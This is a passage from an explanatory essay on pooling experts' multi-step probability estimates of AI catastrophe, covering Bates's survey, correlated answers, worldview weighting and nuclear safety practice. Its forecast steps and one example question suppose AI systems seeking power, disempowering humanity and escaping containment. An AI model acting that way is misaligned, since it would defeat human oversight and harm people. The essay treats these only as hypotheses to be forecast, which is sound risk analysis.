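Among the nine reviewers, the gap is in the opposite direction. Their median answers for the six steps are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%, while the median of their products is 3.5%, which is Tarsney's product. One low answer makes a reviewer's product low, but the reviewers gave their low answers at different steps. The anonymous software engineer gave 80% or more for three premises and only 10% for power-seeking. Garfinkel's lowest answer was 15%, for alignment difficulty. The median at each step doesn't depend on how low the lowest answers are, so multiplying the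 medians gives the estimate of a reviewer with no strong doubts, even though most of the nine strongly doubted at least one step.

### Geometric means

To find the geometric mean of n numbers, one multiplies them together and takes the nth root. If expert i gives the first step probability aᵢ and the second step probability bᵢ, then:

(a₁a₂…aₙ)^(1/n) × (b₁b₂…bₙ)^(1/n) = (a₁b₁ × a₂b₂ × … × aₙbₙ)^(1/n)

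The left side pools each step and then multiplies, while the right side multiplies each expert's steps and then pools. The two are always equal because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. For the nine reviewers, both methods give 1.2%.

That agreement does not show that the result is accurate. In the five-step example, where one worldview puts every step at 90% and the other puts every step at 30%, the geometric mean is 3.8% whether the forecaster averages before or after multiplying, but her beliefs imply 29.6%. Using the geometric mean removes the gap by lowering both figures, and the result is even less accurate than the 7.8% she would get by multiplying her arithmetic averages.

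A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic average of the same numbers, and one answer near zero can pull it down far. Without Thorstad's estimate, the reviewers' geometric mean rises from 1.2% to 4.7%. If he had given alignment difficulty 1% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would have been 1.5%, while the average of the nine products would have changed by only about 0.00002 percentage points. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, even if the other eight reviewers were certain of catastrophe.

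Another defect of geometric means of probabilities is that they can fail to add up to 100%. In the two-worldview example, the geometric mean is 52% for a step being true and 26% for its being false, a total of 78%. Forecasters usually avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Forecasters then convert the pooled odds back into a probability, and the probabilities of true and false add up to 100%.

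But with odds, the order of pooling and multiplying matters again. In the five-step example, pooling the odds for each step and then multiplying the resulting probabilities gives 12.8%, while pooling the odds of the two joint probabilities gives 5.6%. The next table compares all four summaries for the nine reviewers.

| Summary | Pool each step, then multiply | Multiply each reviewer's steps, then pool |
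|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Median | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 1.3% |

The same 54 answers therefore give anything from 1.2% to 11.2%. The figures in the last column measure different things. The median is the middle reviewer's estimate, and the geometric means give a typical order of magnitude. Only the arithmetic average gives the probability of catastrophe for someone who thinks each of the nine reviewers is equally likely to be right about the whole argument.

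### Drawing each step from a different person

Some forecasters simulate a panel instead of averaging its answers. They build each forecast by picking a new respondent at random for each step and multiplying the answers. Repeating this thousands of times produces a range of possible risks, which seems more informative than one number.

If a simulation picks a respondent independently for each step, the arithmetic mean of its synthetic forecasts tends towards the product of averages. Picking one respondent each time and using that person's answers for every step gives the average of products. With the nine reviewers, the first kind of simulation would settle near 5.6% and the second near 11.2%. The first kind can combine the reviewers' answers across the six steps in 531,441 ways, only nine of which take every answer from the same reviewer.

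Separate draws also change the spread of results. In the two-member panel, one member gives every step 90% and the other gives every step 30%, so the 32 possible combinations fall into six groups, according to how many steps are given 90%.

| Steps taken from the worried member | Combinations | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 10 | 6.6% |
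| 4 | 5 | 19.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 59.0% |

A simulation that draws each step separately, as if by coin toss, produces the worried member's 59% only about 3% of the time, although half the panel believes it. The other member's 0.2% comes up equally often, and the remaining fifteen-sixteenths of the forecasts match neither member's view.

### The survey in "Dissolving AI Risk"

The best-known simulation of this kind for AI is in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), an essay by Alex Bates, a health economist who also posted it online under the name Froolow. He wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 15% if anyone builds AGI. Bates argued that the best estimate was about 1.6%. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, although Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of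 the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's premises by assuming that somebody builds AGI, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a step in which nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task, so as to exclude misuse. The pooled answers were:

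- 97.2% that people have strong incentives to build and use AGI;
- 72.8% that aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive;
- 62.5% that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task;
- 85.1% that it meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage;
- 57.0% that it goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity;
- 87.2% that this is an existential catastrophe.

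These multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked directly for the overall probability, the pooled answer was 23.2%. All of these figures are geometric means of odds, so the gap between the two totals can't show how consistent any individual respondent was. Bates also acknowledged flaws in the survey, including ambiguous wording about alignment.

His method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when reasonable-looking estimates suggest there should be many. The average number of civilisations can be large even when there is a good chance that there are none. Suppose God tossed a coin and made ten billion civilisations if it landed heads and none if tails. The expected number would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of finding nobody.

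Bates applied the same approach to his survey by generating 5,000 synthetic forecasts, with a separate random draw for each step. About half came out below 3%. He explains that this happens because a low answer shrinks the product and a high one can't raise it again. Four draws of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1%, and even a sixth draw of 100% would leave it there. He summarised the 5,000 forecasts by their geometric mean of odds, which was 1.6%. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

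Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* comes from changing the order of two calculations, though the paper presents it as the result of taking uncertainty seriously. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gets 18.7% by pooling the odds for each step and then multiplying, and 1.6% by multiplying first and then pooling. The table for the nine reviewers showed that this change alone can make the answer several times lower. Bates accepted in discussion that he had switched methods, and said he had multiplied the pooled steps because existing multi-step estimates implicitly did the same.

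Uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower the arithmetic mean when the draws are independent. If half the respondents move up ten points on one step and the other half move down ten, the average for that step stays the same, and so does the product of averages. One commenter therefore predicted that the simulation's arithmetic mean would match the product of the six steps' arithmetic averages. Bates calculated that product as 9.74%, close to the simulated 9.65%, and attributed the difference to missing answers in the survey.

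### Correlated answers

Bates calls his method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". He gives the example that copying a human brain into a computer might turn out to be the easiest way to build AGI. The system would then start with human values, which would make alignment easier too. A simulation that draws each answer separately can't represent this connection.

A commenter gave a more extreme example. One forecaster assigns 10% to each of six steps and another assigns 99% to each, so their joint probabilities are one in a million and 94%. The average of the two is 47%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.4%. The commenter thought such wide differences probably reflected different models of the world rather than separate opinions about each step. The commenter also thought that anyone who learned the worried forecaster was wrong about the first step should trust her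 less on the rest.

Bates replied that the correlations in his survey were too small to matter much, and he published a matrix of the correlations between answers to each pair of questions. It contained more correlation than chance would produce, and more of it was positive than negative, but most of it involved the question of whether alignment is hard. The commenter found this reassuring.

Small correlations can add up, though, because six steps form fifteen pairs. Another commenter suggested testing more directly by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the synthetic forecasts. If the answers were unrelated, the two sets of results should look alike. Bates ran the test and reported the following figures.

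| Summary | Separate draws | Whole respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | about 9.6% | about 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | about 2.3% |

Keeping each respondent's answers together raises the arithmetic mean by a factor of 1.8, close to the factor of two for the nine reviewers. Missing answers make the comparison inexact, but they would have to be very unusual to explain a difference this large. Bates concluded that correlation might be lowering his result by about half. He didn't think this invalidated an estimate whose uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

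Bates had also tried merging steps that seemed too closely linked to draw separately. In this version, one respondent supplies both the probability of disempowerment and the probability that disempowerment is a catastrophe, and deployment and exposure to dangerous inputs are paired in the same way. Very low risks became somewhat less common, and the geometric mean hardly changed. Bates took this as evidence that correlation between some of the steps wouldn't overturn his conclusions. But the simulation still drew the four remaining steps separately, so it kept only the dependence within the two merged pairs. It would still miss the effect of a general outlook that influences both alignment and disempowerment, the two premises on which the nine reviewers' answers were most strongly correlated.

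The headline figure is also sensitive to extreme answers. Leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a commenter asked Bates to do, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to roughly 7%.

### Which average to bet on

The commenters' main objection was that no one should bet as if the probability were 1.6%. According to Bates, about 5% of his synthetic forecasts put the risk at 50% or more. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is that high, this possibility alone contributes at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so the total must be higher than 1.6%.

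This problem doesn't arise with the Fermi paradox, because the average there is a number of civilisations and the question is about a probability. In Bates's simulation, each result is already a probability. If a fair coin toss decides whether humanity faces a 3% or a 33% chance of extinction, the average, 18%, is the correct overall chance of extinction.

One critic made the point with a game. You toss a fair coin and then a bent one, which is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or 98% of the time. You win if both tosses land heads. Your chance of winning is 1% with one bent coin and 49% with the other, so it is 25% overall. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, playing is worthwhile because you gain $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, at which the game would seem to lose you about $11 on average.

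Bates only mildly preferred the geometric mean of odds, which he saw as a reasonable default for combining forecasts. A forecasting researcher quoted by one commenter knew of two large studies in which it had produced more accurate forecasts than the median or the arithmetic average. But the same researcher recommends the arithmetic average when the numbers come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. The fast and gradual worldviews are models of this kind. A geometric mean may correct for small errors that survey respondents make in weighing the same evidence, but if they differ because they hold rival worldviews, it gives too little weight to the possibility that the worried ones are right.

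He replied more broadly that arguing about averages misses the point of the essay, which is that the spread of possible risks matters more than any single figure. He compared the problem to buying a house whose wiring may be faulty. The buyer hears that houses in the area have about a 10% chance of catching fire each year, then learns that the chance is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% for the others. No house has a 10% risk, and the two kinds need different precautions, so she should find out who wired the house. Bates likewise wanted funders to spend much more on learning whether the world is high-risk or low-risk.

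This is good advice, and it is compatible with the critics' argument. Until the buyer finds out who wired her house, she still has to decide whether to insure it, and she needs the average to do that. She can use the spread to work out how much it would be worth paying to find out.

A critic added that the spread can mislead unless it reflects something people can't change. A 10% risk could come from an even split between 1% and 19%, or from a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk. In the second example, trying to reduce the risk might seem pointless because the outcome looks almost settled. But the work would be valuable if policy could move the world from the dangerous case to the safe one. That could be true if the safe case is the one where only well-resourced developers, who can afford alignment teams, are able to build AGI. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities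 because respondents were asked only for probabilities, not their reasons.

Bates's simulation draws each step separately, so a single forecast can mix worried and unworried answers. If respondents' answers are positively correlated across steps, this makes very high risks rarer in the simulation than among his respondents. A funder who used it to decide how much to prepare for a high-risk world would probably prepare too little.

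## Estimating methods that keep the dependence

A forecaster working alone can keep each of her worldviews intact by finishing the whole calculation for one before starting the next. Bates's test did much the same for its respondents' worldviews by using whole respondents.

### One worldview at a time

Suppose her estimate has three steps: companies build AI that can do most scientific research by 2050, some of these systems seek power on a large scale, and people fail to contain them. She considers the fast and gradual worldviews, plus a "managed" one in which AI advances quickly but governments and companies handle it well. She gives each worldview a weight. Then she assumes one worldview is right and estimates all three steps under it before moving to the next.

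| Worldview | Weight | AI built | Seeks power | Containment fails | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 37.8% |
| Managed | 30% | 80% | 30% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Gradual | 40% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.8% |

Averaging the last column by weight gives her joint probability:

0.30 × 37.8% + 0.30 × 4.8% + 0.40 × 0.8% = 13.1%

If she averaged each step first, she would get 67%, 38% and 28%, which multiply to only 7.1%.

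She is probably less sure of the weights than of anything else in the table, so she should try others.

| Fast | Managed | Gradual | Average of products | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 13.1% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 27.5% | 22.2% |

The estimate depends mostly on the fast worldview. Moving ten points of weight from gradual to fast adds 3.7 percentage points to the estimate, while moving them from gradual to managed adds only 0.4. With the original weights, a ten-point cut in the chance of containment failure under the fast worldview lowers the total by 1.9 points, while a ten-point increase under the gradual worldview raises it by only 0.3. She should therefore spend most of her time on the weight she gives the fast worldview and on the three probabilities in its row.

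This method requires twelve numbers instead of three, and a six-step argument with three worldviews would require twenty-one. The weights are still judgements, because nobody has a record of past worlds from which to estimate them. She also has to use the weights she holds today. If she gives the fast worldview extra weight because she is already imagining a world with powerful AI, she counts the first step twice.

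Her list of worldviews is bound to be incomplete. She could reserve 10% of the weight for possibilities she hasn't thought of and shrink the other weights in proportion. If she has no idea how risky those possibilities are, her estimate becomes a range from 11.8% to 21.8%. Unlisted worldviews could therefore raise her original 13.1% much more than they could lower it.

A worldview can itself be a mixture. On the fast worldview, her 70% and 60% for the last two steps might be averages over a reckless industry, where both are 90%, and a cautious one, where they are 50% and 30%. If she considers the two equally likely, separating them raises the total from 13.1% to 14.7%. She could instead leave the fast worldview undivided and raise its last figure from 60% to 69%, the chance that containment fails given that the systems have sought power. She can stop dividing worldviews when another division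 barely changes the total.

### Recording the weights after each step

Forecasters who prefer to give one probability per step can still keep the dependence. After each step they suppose true, they write down how much they now believe each worldview. For the three-step example, the reweighting calculation gives these figures:

| Point reached | Fast | Managed | Gradual | Probability of the next step |
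|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30% | 30% | 40% | 67% |
| AI built | 40.3% | 35.8% | 23.9% | 44% |
| AI has sought power | 64.5% | 24.6% | 10.9% | 45% |
| Containment has failed | 86.6% | 11.0% | 2.4% | – |

The probabilities in the last column again multiply to 13.1%. When she assumes the first two steps are true, her probability for the third rises from 28% to 45%, because her weight on the fast worldview more than doubles.

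A critic can check a record like this. If Bentham's Bulldog had published one, Harms could have pointed to the row he disputed.

She can check her estimates by taking the steps in a different order. If she starts with the failure of containment and works backwards, the correct figures are 28%, 54% and 86%, which also multiply to 13.1%. If her estimates give different products in the two orders, at least one of them is wrong.

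But reweighting can't account for a worldview that isn't on her list. Large-scale power-seeking by AI might convince her that all three of her worldviews were mistaken. She could also update twice on the same evidence, first by shifting weight to the fast worldview because AI has sought power, and then by raising that worldview's figure for containment for no further reason.

### Estimating the whole argument directly

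She could also estimate directly how likely it is that all three steps are true, without multiplying anything. She should do this before she calculates the product, because 13.1% will be hard to ignore once she has seen it. Like Good Judgment's survey question, hers should cover only the listed steps.

Suppose she says 20%. That figure and 13.1% can't both describe her beliefs, but either could be wrong. She may have updated too little on the earlier steps, or she may have overestimated the chance of all the steps happening, as people often do. To decide, she can work out what 20% would require. With the first two steps unchanged, the chance that containment then fails would have to be 68% instead of 45%. Or she would have to move about 19 points of weight from the gradual worldview to the fast one. If she can't accept either change, or some smaller mixture of the two, she should distrust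 the 20%.

Estimating the probability of every way the argument could end makes it harder to overestimate the chance that all its steps are true. Her numbers imply a 33% chance that companies don't build such AI, a 38% chance that they build it but it doesn't seek power on a large scale, a 16% chance that it seeks power on that scale but people contain it, and a 13% chance that all three steps are true. These must add up to 100%. In the experiment with pairs of future events, different people answered each question, so nobody could notice that the answers added up to far too much.

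Even if her direct estimate matches the product, both could be wrong. If she has overlooked a dangerous worldview, it will probably be missing from both.

### Restating the argument

Carlsmith's appendix restates his six premises in three ways. The next table shows the two shorter versions side by side. Each figure is conditional on the premises in the rows above it being true.

| Needed for catastrophe | Probability | Enough for safety | Probability |
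|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems are possible and affordable | 65% | They are not | 35% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 35% | They are not | 65% |
| Misaligned systems disempower people, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | This does not happen | 80% |
| All three | about 5% | At least one | about 95% |

Any one of the conditions for safety is enough, so their chances add up as follows:

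35% + (65% × 65%) + (65% × 35% × 80%) = 95.5%

The third version lists six conditions for safety, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, and again gives about 95%.

Each of these safety figures is 100% minus the matching figure for catastrophe, which is why Soares called this the same argument in reverse. A restatement can reveal an error only if the forecaster estimates the new version from scratch, perhaps weeks later, or gives it to someone who hasn't seen the old one. Carlsmith doubted that his restatements did much to prevent bias, though he found the cross-checking somewhat helpful.

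Merging premises is a better test than reversing them, because it calls for new judgements. Carlsmith's full argument gives a 5.1% chance of catastrophe. In the short version, the first two premises have a 22.8% chance of both being true, so the third should get at least 23% to be consistent with the full argument. He gave it 20%. The short version therefore gives a lower estimate than the full one, contrary to the usual worry that having fewer premises raises the estimate, but the difference is tiny compared with his uncertainty.

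The forecaster with three worldviews could merge her last two steps and ask how likely it is, if companies build such AI, that it seeks power and people fail to contain it. The correct answer is 20%, but multiplying her averages for those two steps gives 11%. Splitting steps can also be useful. Carlsmith worried about what short lists hide and thought it might be valuable to expand his argument into many more premises, but he didn't attempt it.

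### Panels

A panel organiser can apply the first procedure to people instead of worldviews, and use the weighting rule if she also wants a pooled figure for each step.

To do this she needs everyone to answer every question, because she can't multiply a row with a gap in it. She should also publish the rows, so that readers can try other weights and see whether one or two people account for most of the average. This method prevents errors in pooling but doesn't correct the members' own errors. If every member updates too little when supposing the earlier steps true, their estimates will be too low, and so will the average.

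### Shared failure rates in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. To estimate how often a reactor's core might be damaged, they consider combinations of failures, such as two valves that both fail to open. They often have too little data on a particular valve, so they estimate its failure rate from the records of all similar valves. If that estimate is too low for one valve, it is also too low for the others.

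Apostolakis and Kaplan described the resulting dependence in 1981. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls it the state-of-knowledge correlation and explains how to handle it in NUREG-1855, its 2017 guidance on uncertainty. Let X be the uncertain probability that a valve of this type fails. If the valves fail independently once X is known, both fail with probability X². As in Eckhardt and Lee's formula for software, the average of X² exceeds the square of the average of X by the variance of X. Eckhardt and Lee's weights were the proportions in which inputs arrive, while the weights here represent engineers' uncertainty about a single type of valve, so the nuclear case is closer to that of a forecaster unsure which worldview is right.

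In an example that uses Apostolakis and Kaplan's data, the average failure probability is 1.5 in a thousand. Squaring it gives 2.3 double failures in a million, but the correct figure is 6.0 in a million, about 2.7 times as many. Treating the two probabilities as unrelated also gives a variance about 51 times too small, which makes the answer look far too certain.

Analysts usually do these calculations by simulation. The NRC tells them to group components whose failure rates come from the same data. In each run, they draw one rate for the group and use it for every component in it. If they draw a separate rate for each component, they underestimate the average risk. Components of the same type can go in different groups if engineers estimated their rates from different data. The difference between the two methods shrinks as a plant collects its own records.

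*Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis* (Deng, 2018) shows how the correction varies, with figures for backup equipment that has to run for 24 hours.

| All of these fail | With one shared rate | With separate rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | 58 in a billion | 19 in a billion | 3 |
| Three pumps | 41 in a trillion | 2.7 in a trillion | 15 |
| Two diesel generators | 532 in a million | 362 in a million | 1.5 |

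Adding a third pump raises the ratio from 3 to 15, much as adding steps to a forecast widens the gap. The ratio is smaller for generators because engineers' uncertainty about the generators' failure rate is smaller relative to the average rate.

Drawing one shared rate misses some kinds of dependence. A single event, such as a maintenance error, can disable both pumps whatever their failure rate. Deng puts the chance of such a common-cause failure at about 9 in a million, roughly 160 times the 58 in a billion in the table. The NRC warns that accounting for one kind of dependence, whether from a shared rate or a common cause, doesn't account for the other. In an AI forecast, common causes correspond to dependence within a worldview.

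The NRC also warns about discarding combinations that look negligible. A plant model can contain a huge number of them, so analysts drop those below a cutoff, such as one in a billion per year. If they apply the cutoff before accounting for the shared rate, they may drop combinations that belong in the model. A forecaster could make the same mistake by dismissing a route to catastrophe because the averaged probabilities of its steps multiply to almost zero.

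Nuclear regulators mostly judge safety by the arithmetic mean, the average that Bates's critics recommended. According to the NRC, the mean in a typical study lies around the 70th to 80th percentile of the possible risk values.

To follow nuclear practice, an AI forecaster would draw one worldview in each run, with probability equal to its weight, and use that worldview's probabilities for every step. In the three-step example, the average over many runs would be close to 13.1%. Carlsmith tried a rough simulation that drew each premise's probability from a range. He noted that it narrowed the spread of his results a little but missed some kinds of correlation.

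### Conditional trees

A forecaster can also ask how her final estimate would change if some event happened along the way. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find good events to ask about. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and then for events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability significantly.

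They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. One was whether, by 2050, developers will have had to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it showed power-seeking behaviour. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what extinction risk they would assign if the event did or didn't happen.

A forecaster's answers have to be consistent with each other. Suppose she puts the overall risk at 13% and gives a warning event a 20% chance. If the event would raise her estimate to 30%, its absence must lower her estimate to about 9%, because 20% of 30% plus 80% of 9% is roughly 13%. If she says her estimate would stay at 13% without the event, she has made a mistake.

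McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much a forecaster should expect the answer to change her estimate. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the world responding badly, reached only 6.3% of the maximum score, and the best platform question reached 0.3%.

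Because the answers are recorded, researchers can also ask the same people again once an event has happened. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this as questions begin to resolve in 2030. Until then, the forecasters are only supposing that the events have happened. If they update as little as the students did in the election experiment, their answers will make informative events look unimportant.

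The study was also small and laborious. It involved more than twenty interviews, but only eight people gave forecasts, and they made some of those forecasts very quickly. The method doesn't replace multiplication either, because a list of informative events isn't a complete argument for catastrophe.

### Recording ignorance separately

Some risk analysts object to asking for a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mainly from ignorance and that probability handles ignorance poorly.

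He illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. Judging by the sides you have seen, you might reasonably put the probability of a star at 1/3. But you know for certain only that one of the six sides has a star, which Lohn calls a Belief of 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between the two measures your ignorance.

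For AI, he suggests that experts divide 100% between confidence in catastrophe, confidence in no catastrophe, and ignorance. An expert who reports a 25% probability might have 25% confidence in catastrophe and 75% in no catastrophe. Another who reports the same probability might have 0.1% confidence in catastrophe, 0.3% in no catastrophe, and 99.6% ignorance. The first expert thinks catastrophe is fairly implausible, while the second hardly knows anything about it.

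Lohn also shows how much pooled estimates depend on what the experts' numbers mean. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each offers some evidence for catastrophe and neither offers any against it. If the rest is confidence in safety, one standard rule gives 4.2%. Another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%, because it treats their disagreement as ignorance. Experts who have read the same articles aren't independent, so he recommends a formula for them that gives a result closer to an average.

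He proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that one won't. For a multi-step estimate, it would make sense to ask both questions about every step. A 60% that mostly reflects ignorance is more likely to change when the forecaster assumes the earlier steps are true than a 60% based on plenty of evidence.

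Lohn acknowledges that the rules for combining evidence can disagree and sometimes give paradoxical results, and that experts may be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility because they have less practice with them. He allows that probability may turn out to be the best tool. A decision-maker with a wide range between Belief and Plausibility also needs a rule for choosing what to do.

These measures don't remove the dependence between steps either. Suppose the evidence gives a forecaster a Belief of 30% in each of three steps. If the evidence for each step comes from an independent source, her Belief in all three is 2.7%. But if one source supports all three, and she thinks that source is 30% likely to be reliable, her Belief in all three is 30%.
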